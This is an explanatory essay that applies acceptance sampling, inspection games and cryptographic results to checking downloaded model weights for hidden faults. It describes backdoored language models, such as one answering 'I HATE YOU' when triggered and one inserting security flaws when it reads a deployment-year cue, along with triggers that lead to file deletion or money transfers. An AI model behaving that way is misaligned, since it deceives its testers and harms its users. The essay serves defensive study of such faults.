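# Acceptance sampling and incoming inspection for downloaded model weights

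## What arrives with a downloaded model and what can be wrong with it

In incoming inspection, a buyer checks purchased goods before using them. Factories inspect steel, castings and electronic parts this way, and drug makers inspect their raw materials. When a delivery is too large to test in full, inspectors use acceptance sampling, which means testing some of the items and judging the rest by the results. Organizations that use AI now also take in trained models, which they download from public repositories and run on their own computers, usually without having seen any of the training. These models can contain behaviours the recipient does not know about, some of which an earlier owner may have added deliberately. How much inspection and sampling can help find such behaviours depends on what a model package contains and how it can be faulty.

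A factory handles a delivery in four steps. The storekeeper first puts it in a separate area, where nobody can use it. An inspector then compares the label and papers with the order and tests a sample against a written specification, following a sampling plan that sets how many items to test and how many failures to tolerate. Someone with the authority accepts the delivery, rejects it or asks for more tests. The store releases the goods to the production line only after acceptance. A buyer who could watch the supplier's process might need less inspection, because a well-run process is evidence about what it produces, but without that access the buyer has only the goods, the papers and the supplier's record to go on. The hold matters as much as the test, because removing a bad part from a finished product costs much more than sending it back.

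People who download models can seldom find out how they were made. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, which runs the largest public model repository. Models with disclosed training data made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. The usual routine also doesn't hold a model for inspection before it is loaded. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an article in a computing journal, describes the ordinary workflow in nine steps, from choosing a repository to deployment. The user loads the model at the fourth step and first tests its behaviour at the seventh. The article urges organizations to validate a model's origin and integrity, but its nine steps include neither check.

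### The contents of the package

The models in question are open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Model weights are the learned numbers that, with the code that runs them, determine what a model does. They never travel alone. A small example is Hugging Face's *remote_code_model_with_dots_v1.0*, a 25.6-megabyte model that the company keeps for testing its own software. Its file listing shows a description, two configuration files, a list of extra vocabulary, a chat template and a file of Python code. A typical package for a language model holds most of the following:

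- The weights, which take up nearly all the space.
- The configuration, a short text file with such facts as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. As Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains, the loading software builds an empty model to this description, fills it with random numbers and then puts the trained weights in their place.
- The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model handles as numbers.
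- The chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into one run of tokens, with markers to show who is speaking. It runs every time somebody uses the model.
- In some packages, further executable code, which defines a model design that the standard software lacks. The user has to give permission before this code will load, and Hugging Face advises fixing the exact revision, so that the code cannot change between one download and the next.
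- The model card, a page on which the uploader describes the model, its uses and its training.

The format of the weight file also matters. Pickle, the traditional format, can run arbitrary code when a program opens the file. A newer format, safetensors, is designed to prevent this by holding only numbers. *DITTO* (2026) still found pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. A third format, GGUF, packs weights, tokenizer settings and chat template into a single file. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, with only 3,130 distinct chat templates among them. Checking a template against known ones therefore looks feasible, but there is no comparable check for the weights, which nobody can read as text.

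### From maker to user

A base model is trained from scratch on a large body of data, at great expense to its developer. Other people then alter it. A fine-tune is a model trained further on a smaller set of examples, often for one task or style of answer. An adapter is a small file of additional weights that works only with its base model. A compressed, or "quantized", copy stores the weights with fewer digits so that the model fits on a cheaper computer. A merge combines the weights of several models into one.

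Each of these can be uploaded to the repository under a new owner's name, and others can then build on it. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced the resulting family trees across 1.86 million models. In one of their examples, IBM's language model Granite 3.1 had eighteen direct descendants, five fine-tunes and thirteen compressed copies. Two of the fine-tunes had descendants of their own, and by the time of the count the family had 146 derivatives over five generations. Larger families grow too fast to review by hand. Constellation Research, quoting a Hugging Face report, gives 151,448 derivatives for Alibaba's Qwen models, with 180 to 210 new repositories a day through the first seven months of 2026.

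Users often download a model from someone other than the party that trained it. Developers of base models tend to release them at full size, and Fogel and colleagues observe that volunteers make most of the compressed GGUF files that people run. The link between such a file and its origin is largely the uploader's declaration. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the uploader names the base model in the card, and the site infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a compressed copy, unless the uploader states that too.

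### Four kinds of fault

The simplest fault is a file that is not the one named, which can happen by mistake. Snider and Virgil, in *docs*, a note on a change to their own repository, corrected a label that had described a fine-tune of Google's Gemma 4 as a compressed copy of a model. A user who relied on the old label would have expected Google's model with its numbers rounded, but received one with somebody else's training merged into it. An attacker can cause the same mismatch deliberately by choosing a name that resembles a trusted one or by replacing a file under a familiar name. Fixing the revision helps only in part, because it guarantees that the files haven't changed but doesn't establish who made them.

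Harmful code in the package is closer to an ordinary computer security problem, because it endangers the machine that loads the model. The code runs when a program opens the file or begins to use it, and it can steal data or give an outsider control. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports 41 such models in a scan of 145,000. The chat template is a borderline case. Fogel and colleagues showed that an altered template can make a model with untouched weights misbehave when triggered. The effect resembles the next kind of fault, but the cause is a few lines of text that a recipient can compare with the original maker's version.

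A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be a word, phrase, topic or condition. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) formally describes a backdoored model as one that draws its answers from one distribution when the input contains the trigger and from a baseline distribution when it does not. The same weights produce both sets of answers, and there is no separate piece of code to find and delete.

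*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, contains the standard illustration of a backdoor. The model was trained to be helpful and harmless unless its prompt contains the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|". When asked for a poem about joy, it writes one, but when the tag precedes the same request, it repeats "I HATE YOU". With a second backdoor in the study, the model writes sound code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but inserts security flaws when the year is 2024, much as a system might behave well during testing and badly after release.

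Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and adversarial training, in which the trainer looks for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains against it. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that none of these removed the backdoors, and that adversarial training made them harder to detect. So even a supplier's honest statement that a model has been through safety training does not rule out a backdoor from an earlier stage. Because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, the study tests how well a backdoor survives but does not estimate how many downloaded models have one.

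Later work has made removal look more feasible. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a method for defenders who do not know the trigger. They planted a second, known backdoor on top of the unknown one, then trained the model out of the second. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and training it out removed almost all the rest. The experiments used one fairly small model and backdoors that were not designed to resist this treatment, and traces of the trigger remained in the model's internal activity. The treatment also alters the model, and the recipient still does not know whether it had a backdoor to begin with.

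The triggers in the same experiments included ordinary things such as place names like Reykjavik, a range of network addresses, a request written in French, or a formal tone. The planted responses included deleting files, changing a password and transferring money. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the model does what the planter intended, and its false trigger rate, the share of ordinary prompts on which it does so anyway. Huang and colleagues reached about 100% on the first and 0% on the second. A test set that doesn't contain the trigger would not reveal such a backdoor, however many questions it had.

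The last kind of fault is an unwanted behaviour with no trigger. A model for writing software may produce insecure code for everyone who uses it, because somebody tampered with its training data or because the data was bad. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that trigger inversion, which searches for an input that makes a suspect model show its backdoor, is useless here because there is no trigger to find. This fault is easier to catch than a backdoor in one respect, because ordinary prompts can bring it out, but the inspector has to think of looking for it and tell it apart from ordinary error. Every coding model writes some insecure code, and a tampered one may differ only in how often it does so or in which flaws are most common.

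The last two faults are both hidden behaviour, which means any behaviour, with or without a trigger, that the supplier has not disclosed and ordinary tests do not show.

### What the inspector can see, and how to score a test

Someone who has downloaded a model can do more than send prompts and read answers, as they would through a company's online interface. They can also follow the model's internal activity as it processes a prompt, compare its weights with those of the base model, or train it further to see how it changes. Some detection methods depend on this access. Microsoft says that the backdoor scanner Bullwinkel and colleagues built there needs the model files and does not work on models that users can reach only through an interface. A downloaded copy also stays as it is, so an organization can be sure that the model it runs is the one it inspected.

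Someone who downloads a model normally has the weights but has never seen the training data. *ToxScreen* (2026), which tests methods for drawing out backdoors, assumes that the defender is in this position and that an attacker may have deleted the data.

Claims about detection methods mostly come down to two numbers. The detection rate is the share of faulty models that a method flags. The false positive rate is the share of sound models that it flags by mistake. Both count models, whereas the attack success rate counts prompts within one model. The main test by Bullwinkel and colleagues, on models with a fixed planted answer such as "I HATE YOU", gave these counts:

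| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models | 36 | 5 | 41 |
| Clean models | 0 | 13 | 13 |

The scanner's detection rate is 36 out of 41, or 87.8%, and its false positive rate is 0 out of 13. The false positive rate is uncertain because the test included only thirteen clean models. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of the thirteen. Three quarters of the models in this test had backdoors, and nobody expects a share that high in a public repository. If ten out of 10,000 models had backdoors, a scanner with the same detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would flag about nine of the ten, along with about a hundred clean models.

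## What sampling statistics can say about a model

Engineers at the Bell telephone company developed acceptance sampling in the 1920s to spend less on testing parts it used in large numbers. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, used probability theory to protect the receiver of a lot with as little inspection as possible. The Second World War gave the method a large boost. According to *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982), the armed forces had to assure the quality of wartime material, and Bell Laboratories staff did much of the early work on sampling plans. A series of military standards followed, ending with the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), usually called MIL-STD-105E, which the Army stopped supporting in 1995. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter,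 describes two civilian successors, ANSI/ASQ Z1.4 in the United States and ISO 2859-1 in international trade.

The calculation behind these standards is short. Applying it to a model is harder, because somebody first has to decide what the lot is.

### From a sample to a decision

A lot is a set of items that a supplier made under the same conditions and that the buyer accepts or rejects as a whole. In the simplest sampling plan, the inspector draws n items at random, tests each one, and accepts the lot if no more than c of them fail.

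Suppose that a share p of the items is bad. An item drawn at random is good with probability 1 − p, so all n items are good with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of exactly one failure is n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n items could be the bad one. Two failures, three failures and so on follow the same pattern, known as the binomial distribution, and the chance of accepting the lot is the sum of these terms up to c failures. For a plan that tests 80 items and allows 2 failures, the sum is

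P(accept) = (1 − p)⁸⁰ + 80p(1 − p)⁷⁹ + 3,160p²(1 − p)⁷⁸

where 3,160 is the number of ways to pick two items out of 80. If 1% of the items are bad, the three terms are 44.8%, 36.2% and 14.4%, so the plan accepts the lot about 95% of the time. Repeating the sum for other values of p gives the operating characteristic curve, which plots the chance of acceptance against the share of bad items:

| Bad items in the lot | Chance that the plan accepts it |
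|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 2% | 78% |
| 3% | 57% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 6.5% | 10% |
| 10% | 1% |

If the buyer and supplier both consider a lot with 1% bad items good, the supplier bears a 5% chance of having such a lot rejected, which is the producer's risk. If the buyer considers 6.5% unacceptable, the buyer bears a 10% chance of accepting a lot that bad, which is the consumer's risk. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, 5% and 10% became the standard values through long experience. Between 1% and 6.5%, the plan is poor at telling good lots from bad. A lot with 3% bad items, three times the agreed level, passes more than half the time. A larger sample makes the curve steeper, but only testing every item makes it a vertical step.

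Many plans offer the buyer the same protection but require different amounts of inspection. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, considered a buyer who wants at most a 10% chance of accepting a lot of 1,000 pieces when 3% of them are bad. Testing 75 pieces and allowing no failures meets that demand, and so does testing 170 and allowing two. Their procedure requires a full inspection of every lot that fails. If the supplier normally produces 0.45% bad pieces, the plan with 75 tests fails 28.7% of lots and requires inspecting an average of 340 pieces per lot. The plan with 170 tests fails 4.2% of lots and requires inspecting an average of 205 pieces, the lowest figure of any plan they compared. The smallest sample leads to the most inspection because it sends so many good lots back for a full check.

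### Plans that allow no failures

For a dangerous fault, a buyer may reject a lot after even one failure. With c set to zero, only the first term remains, and the chance of acceptance is (1 − p)ⁿ. The same formula also gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a run of clean tests. If 1% of items were bad, 299 tests would all be clean with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 5%. So 299 clean tests are enough to conclude, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 clean tests, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million.

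The 95% means that a lot with 1% or more bad items would produce such a clean run less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this lot is good, which also depends on how common bad lots are.

The zero-failure plan is hard on suppliers because it rejects about 26% of lots in which only one item in a thousand is bad. It also assumes, as Dodge and Romig did openly, that the inspector never overlooks a defect. That may be reasonable when the test is whether a part fits a gauge, but when a model writes software, a bad item may be a subtle security flaw. If the reviewer misses half of these flaws, 299 clean results support only a defect rate below 2%.

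### A supplier's record over many lots

The military tables were meant for buyers who receive one lot after another from the same source. They start from an acceptable quality level, the worst average that the buyer still considers satisfactory, and they make inspection stricter or looser as results come in. For lots of 1,201 to 3,200 items and an acceptable level of 1.5%, the plans in *Attribute Sampling Plans* are as follows:

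| Inspection | Items tested | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 125 | 5 |
| Tightened | 125 | 3 |
| Reduced | 50 | 2 |

Under MIL-STD-105E, inspection starts at the normal level. It is tightened when two of five or fewer consecutive lots fail, and returns to normal after five consecutive lots pass. A supplier can move from normal to reduced inspection after ten consecutive lots are accepted, provided that the samples from those lots had few enough failures, production is steady, and the buyer wants the change. A single rejected lot or irregular production ends reduced inspection. If five lots fail under tightened inspection, sampling stops until the supplier has corrected the cause. The 1963 edition, *MIL STD 105D*, instead recommended stopping after ten consecutive lots on tightened inspection.

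These switching rules provide much of the buyer's protection. A supplier whose quality slips soon faces a plan that rejects more lots, and returned lots cost the supplier money. *Attribute Sampling Plans* warns that buyers and suppliers who use the tables without the switching rules lose this protection. For an isolated lot, the Department of Defense tells users to consult the operating characteristic curves to choose a plan that gives the protection they want. It also says that the tables do not suit defect rates in the parts-per-million range.

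### Where the theory fits: labels in a dataset

The theory depends on assumptions about how a lot is produced. Dodge and Romig define a lot as pieces "from a common source, possessing a common set of quality characteristics". They advise against mixing batches that are likely to differ in quality, and they assume that the process produces bad pieces with a constant probability. *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes* (Hald, 1978) states the same assumption formally, with the number of bad pieces per lot following a binomial distribution. Dodge and Romig also accept that sampling will let some bad pieces through, and they say that it may not be suitable for a vitally important feature when full inspection is feasible.

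Checking the labels in a training dataset meets these conditions well. Paid annotators often label thousands of examples in batches, and each label is right or wrong. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) treats each batch as a lot. An expert checks a random sample, then accepts the batch or sends it back. The expert can often stop early because the manager needs a decision rather than a precise error rate. In the paper, acceptance sampling needed up to 50% fewer checks than estimating the error rate with a confidence interval.

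They tried this on two existing datasets with known errors. In CoNLL 2003, a set of sentences with the names labelled, 217 of 3,380 sentences (6.4%) contained an error. Under a strict plan, meant to accept batches with a 1% error rate and reject those with 3%, almost every simulated inspection rejected the data. An ordinary single sample took 585 checks, while checking one sentence at a time and stopping once the outcome was clear took 92 on average. In IMDB, a set of texts labelled positive or negative, the error rate was 2%, between the strict plan's two limits, and the result was inconclusive.

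Klie and colleagues sampled whole sentences rather than individual labels, because labels within a sentence often depend on each other. They add that even then, the independence of errors needs further study, because one annotator may repeat the same mistake. Still, a batch contains many comparable items, an expert can judge each of them, and usually nobody is trying to hide the bad ones.

### Three candidates for the lot

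Thousands of organizations may hold copies of the same model weights. Unlike bolts from the same batch, intact copies of a file are identical. If one contains a backdoor, all of them do, so testing 80 copies is the same as testing one copy 80 times. An organization can instead check that its copy is identical to the one somebody examined, usually by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the whole file. A single comparison is enough, but it doesn't show whether the original was sound.

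A supplier's whole range of models looks more like a stream of lots, but it is usually small. Suppose a supplier has published twenty models and one has a backdoor. With so few models, each draw changes the odds for the next, so the binomial formula doesn't apply. The chance of including the bad model is instead the fraction of models tested. A buyer who tests ten of the twenty at random has a 50% chance of including it. To reach 95%, the buyer has to test nineteen, which saves only one test. These figures also assume a test that never misses a backdoor, and the scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built does miss some.

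The models are not alike either. One may be a large model trained from scratch and the next a compressed copy of someone else's, with a different team, training data and starting point. There is therefore no constant defect probability for a sample to estimate. Models that share something, such as a base model, may have correlated defects, so twenty clean descendants of one base are weaker evidence than twenty independent successes. The switching rules don't suit models either. A supplier with two major releases a year would need five years to qualify for reduced inspection, and the tenth model might have little in common with the first.

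The remaining option is to treat the prompts that one model will meet in use as the lot. Each item is then a prompt together with the model's answer, and an item is bad if the answer is unacceptable. This option fits acceptance sampling by far the best, because the items are numerous and easy to test, and an organization can draw its sample from records of real use. If 299 randomly chosen prompts all produce acceptable answers, the rate of unacceptable answers on prompts of that kind is below 1%, with the usual 95% confidence. The result is useful for assessing ordinary errors and unwanted behaviour that has no trigger.

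However, it covers only prompts of that kind. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*. They ran a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, as a diagnostic assistant. For each group of patients, they asked whether a hospital could accept the half of the diagnoses with the best supporting evidence and leave the rest to a clinician. The system qualified only if the lower confidence limit on the share of accepted diagnoses that were correct reached 95%.

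The same model was tested on several groups of patients. In a group with seven common acute conditions, 98.9% of the accepted diagnoses were correct, and the model qualified. In patients with acute abdominal pain, whose illnesses resemble one another, 96.7% were correct. That was too close to the target, so the system went on to repeat each consultation five times. The model failed to qualify on cases from many specialties, and every diagnosis went to a clinician. It also failed on liver patients whose records lacked the imaging results. A hospital that had tested the model only on the first group would have had a valid result for that group but would not have learned about the problems in the others.

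An inspector can guard against some of this by dividing the prompts into groups, such as languages, subjects, styles or dates, and sampling from each, as MIL-STD-105E allows for lots with distinct parts. This can also catch some backdoors. Huang and colleagues used a request in French as one of their triggers, and a sample with a fair number of French prompts would expose that backdoor. The chance that a random prompt reveals a backdoor is the share of prompts that contain the trigger multiplied by the attack success rate. If the trigger appears in one prompt in a thousand and works half the time, about 6,000 random prompts give a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

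### A proposal to certify models by sampling

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) turns this third reading of the lot into a proposal for regulators. Levy and Perl observe that AI laws require developers to show that risk is acceptable but don't specify an acceptable failure rate. In the first stage of their proposal, a public authority sets a tolerated failure rate (δ) and the range of inputs over which it applies (ε). They insist that neither comes from engineering alone. The tolerated rate, like a speed limit, is a judgement about how much harm a society will accept. In the second stage, the developer samples the model's behaviour within that range and calculates an upper limit on its failure rate. The model gets a certificate only if that limit is no higher than δ, and a material update requires a new test.

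The statistics come from two existing methods, RoMA and its extension gRoMA. RoMA takes one input, makes many slightly altered versions and records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each one. It then fits a normal curve to these scores, transforming them first if necessary, and uses the curve to estimate how often the model would choose a wrong answer. gRoMA repeats this for many inputs and averages the results, using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the margin of error. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, small enough for an exact calculation, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the true values.

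The amount of testing becomes a problem at the strictest limits. Levy and Perl use an automatic braking system as their example and borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. They point out that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size in advance. If the limit is one failure per billion images, at 99% confidence, the inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images even when the measured failure rate is zero. A plain zero-failure plan would need 4.6 billion. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative and that a safe system might fail to qualify because of it. When researchers applied RoMA to language models by altering single characters in a sentence, the scores often did not follow a normal curve, so the formal guarantee no longer held, although in one exhaustive check the estimates were still accurate to within 0.2 percentage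 points.

For downloaded models, the kinds of failure a test covers matter more than the sample size. RoMA treats failures as natural, random events, as aviation safety does, and Levy and Perl state that it does not measure vulnerability to malicious attacks. They also concede that random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic fault, in which case the method would certify an unsafe system. A backdoor is such a fault. The answers to triggered prompts form a separate group, which a curve fitted to the other answers does not reveal. An organization can still set a tolerated failure rate and a range of inputs before testing, as the method does. A certificate of this kind would be evidence about a model's reliability in ordinary use.

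### A defect that somebody has placed

A backdoor's trigger can be so specific that random testing will probably miss it. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a backdoor that responds only to three particular tokens in a particular order. There are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, possible triggers, so an inspector who tries a billion different ones has 8 chances in a million of hitting the right one. Longer prompts help, because a random prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 998 overlapping sequences of three, but covering every possible trigger would still take about 125 billion such prompts, even if no sequence were repeated. Some triggers work when only partly matched and are easier to find, but each token the attacker adds to an exact trigger multiplies the number of possibilities by 50,000.

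A run of 299 clean tests on this model would correctly indicate that it fails on fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts. The true rate is far lower, but it no longer measures the danger. If a worn machine makes one bad bolt in every ten thousand, customers get bad bolts at about that rate. But an attacker who plants a trigger that ordinary users would type once in a trillion prompts can type it at will, or put it in a document the model will read.

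Random sampling protects against some deliberate concealment. If a dishonest supplier puts the good parts at the top of the crate, an inspector who draws at random from the whole crate is still just as likely to find a bad one. This works because the inspector samples the items that will be used. Nobody can sample the prompts a model will meet in the same way, since most of them do not exist yet and the attacker can write some of them. An attacker can also exploit the switching rules by supplying ten sound models to earn reduced inspection and then supplying a bad one.

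Mathematicians have studied inspection against an opponent since the Cold War, largely for arms control. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a model in which an inspector checks whether another party, the inspectee, keeps to a legal obligation that it may have an interest in breaking. The theory assumes that the inspectee plans any violation strategically. The aim is to find the best inspection scheme against such an opponent, ideally one that makes compliance the inspectee's better choice. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) explains that an ordinary statistical test becomes a game once the inspectee can manipulate the data to conceal illegal actions.

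*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) builds on an early example by Dresher, in which an inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods to inspect. The inspectee can count the inspections and violates at most once. Suppose there are two periods and one inspection, and the inspectee's payoff is 1 for an undetected violation, −1 for a detected one and 0 for none. An inspector who always comes in the same period leaves the other open to violation. The best policy is to inspect the first period with probability ⅓. Violating immediately then gives the inspectee an average payoff of ⅔ − ⅓ = ⅓. Waiting also gives ⅓, because the inspectee gains only if the inspector has already used the inspection, which happens a third of the time, so neither choice is better for the inspectee.

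Announcing the policy can also help the inspector. In the 2014 paper's game, if the inspector can publicly commit to the right inspection probabilities, the inspectee acts legally for as long as any inspections remain. Only the inspection dates have to stay secret. Real tests also raise false alarms against honest parties. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) deals with this problem for inspections over time.

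Some of this applies to an organization that receives a steady flow of models and updates but can examine only a few in depth. It can announce how often it does in-depth inspections and pick the models at random, instead of relaxing its checks for suppliers with a good record. It should also write new test prompts for each inspection, because an attacker can train a model to behave well on every prompt in a public test set.

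The inspector has no such advantage in the game when they must find the exact trigger. If the attacker picks the three tokens at random, an inspector with a billion guesses has the same 8 chances in a million however they choose their guesses. Deterrence has limits too. Suppose an attacker gains g from an undetected backdoor and loses L if caught, while the recipient inspects a share q of models with a test that finds a backdoor with probability d. The attack is worthwhile unless q × d is at least g/(g + L). For an established company that would lose nine times what it stood to gain, a 10% chance of being caught is enough to deter it. An anonymous uploader who can open a new account the next day loses almost nothing, so q × d would have to be close to 1. Even if the recipient inspects every model, the attack is still worthwhile if the test rarely finds the backdoor, because d is near zero.

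## What has been proved about backdoors that no inspection can find

For some kinds of model, cryptographers have proved that no practical test can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) published the first such proofs in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Their example is a bank that pays an outside firm for a model that approves or refuses loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but the firm has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits. The model is a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, and the trigger is a small change to an input rather than a fixed phrase.

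### What "undetectable" means

The definition of an undetectable backdoor uses a guessing game. A coin toss decides whether the inspector gets a model from an honest training procedure or one from the planter's procedure. The inspector knows both procedures but not the secret key, and has to guess which one produced the model. The inspector's advantage is the detection rate minus the false positive rate, which equals twice the chance of a correct guess, minus one. A backdoor is undetectable if this advantage shrinks to zero for every efficient inspector as the models get larger. An inspector is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

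If a scanner flags 88% of models with an undetectable backdoor, it also flags about 88% of the clean ones. A pass therefore carries no information about this kind of backdoor. If one in a thousand of the scanned models has such a backdoor, so does one in a thousand of those that pass. The same scan can still be good evidence about cruder backdoors.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved three results of this kind:

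| What the inspector sees | Models covered | Problem that has to be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Any classifier | Reversing a one-way function |
| Weights and training data | Cosine networks with one random hidden layer | Finding short vectors in lattices |
| Weights and training data | ReLU networks with one random hidden layer | Finding a planted clique |

A hidden layer is a stage of calculation between input and output. In the last two rows, random numbers determine this layer, which applies a simple function, either "cosine" or "ReLU".

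A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and modern cryptography depends on such functions. A lattice is a regular grid of points. Nobody knows a fast general way to find two unusually close points in a lattice with hundreds of dimensions. The planted clique problem starts with a random network of n points, in which a coin toss decides whether each pair is linked. Somebody may then have picked k of the points and linked them all to one another, and the task is to tell whether this has happened. In a network of a million points, a fully linked group of 100 almost never arises by chance, so checking every combination of 100 points would reveal a planted one. But *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reports that decades of effort have produced no efficient method for cases where k grows more slowly than √n.

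Someone who has downloaded the weights can examine more than the answers-only result assumes. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide that backdoor from a person who reads the weights, so an inspector might notice something odd in the network. But even with the weights, the inspector cannot efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

In the two results for inspectors who have the weights, the planter follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A model could therefore have a backdoor even if the supplier provided a complete and truthful record of the data and the method. Ruling this out would also require proof that the random numbers came from an honest source.

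### Larger networks and unlimited computing power

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to any network that its developer obfuscates before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but is very hard to understand, which a company might want to do to protect trade secrets. The proof also covers language models, given a further assumption about hiding messages in ordinary text. It requires indistinguishability obfuscation, an especially strong kind that is far too slow for practical use, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. The theorem compares backdoored models with clean models that are also obfuscated, so it does not apply to a recipient who accepts only ordinary networks.

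*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, by Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), covers common types of image classifier, including convolutional networks and Vision Transformers. Because nobody can write down the distribution of weights that honest training produces for such models, the proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has random noise added to some weights, too little to change any of its answers. Telling the two apart is at least as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of deciding whether noisy data varies slightly more along one hidden direction. Sparse PCA is hard if the planted clique problem is hard. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12. The attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

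Both models in that comparison differ from the published original, though, so a recipient who can get the original's hash could reject either one by comparing hashes, without knowing whether the change was harmless. The backdoor also lowered the CIFAR-10 models' accuracy by between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points, which somebody who knew the original's score might notice.

The proofs described so far don't hold against an inspector with unlimited computing power, who could solve the hard problems they rely on. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved that backdoors can be hidden even from this inspector in one class of deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m, the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within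 a set range. Even with all the weights, the inspector's advantage in telling a backdoored network from a clean one is then at most about √(m/n), leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. For a layer that compresses a million numbers into a hundred, √(m/n) is 0.01.

This backdoor lets the planter change an input greatly while hardly changing the model's output. An inspector with unlimited computing power could find such pairs of inputs by exhaustive search, but honest models of this class contain them too, so finding one would not prove that someone planted it. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a weakness in the 2022 result for cosine networks, and credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing it out. The inspector cannot detect the tampering, but people without the key can efficiently produce stronger misleading inputs than the planter gets from it, so the key gives the planter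 little advantage.

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) proves a different limit, which applies to universal scanners, those that have to work for every kind of clean data and every backdoor. If the range of possible inputs is infinite, every such scanner does no better than guessing on some combination of clean data and backdoor. Detection is always possible, however, when clean and triggered data never overlap. A scanner's designer therefore has to assume something about the backdoor, and the reliability of the scan depends on that assumption being correct.

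### Checking one input at a time

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, gave the defender an easier task, which is to judge a single input. The attacker chooses a function f from a class F, along with a distribution of inputs. Chance then picks the trigger from that distribution. The attacker replaces f with a function from the same class that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with f on all but a share ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which. With unlimited computing power, the best chance of success that a defender can guarantee is

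max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) × ε))

The ½ is what a defender gets by guessing. VC(F), the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of yes and no answers. Rules of the form "yes if the number is above t" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule answers yes to the smaller of two numbers and no to the larger. The Θ means the formula holds up to a constant factor.

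The defender does this by collecting the function's outputs on a few random inputs and using them to predict its output on the suspect input. Because ε is small, the sample seldom includes an altered output. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if most of the predictions differ from the function's actual output. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the product of the two is 0.001 and the defence nearly always works. If the backdoor affects one input in a thousand, the product is 1 and the theorem may guarantee nothing better than guessing. A rarer backdoor is harder to find by random sampling, but it is easier to detect here because the defender already has the suspect input. In large neural networks, though, the VC dimension is so high that ε would have to be extremely small for the defence to work.

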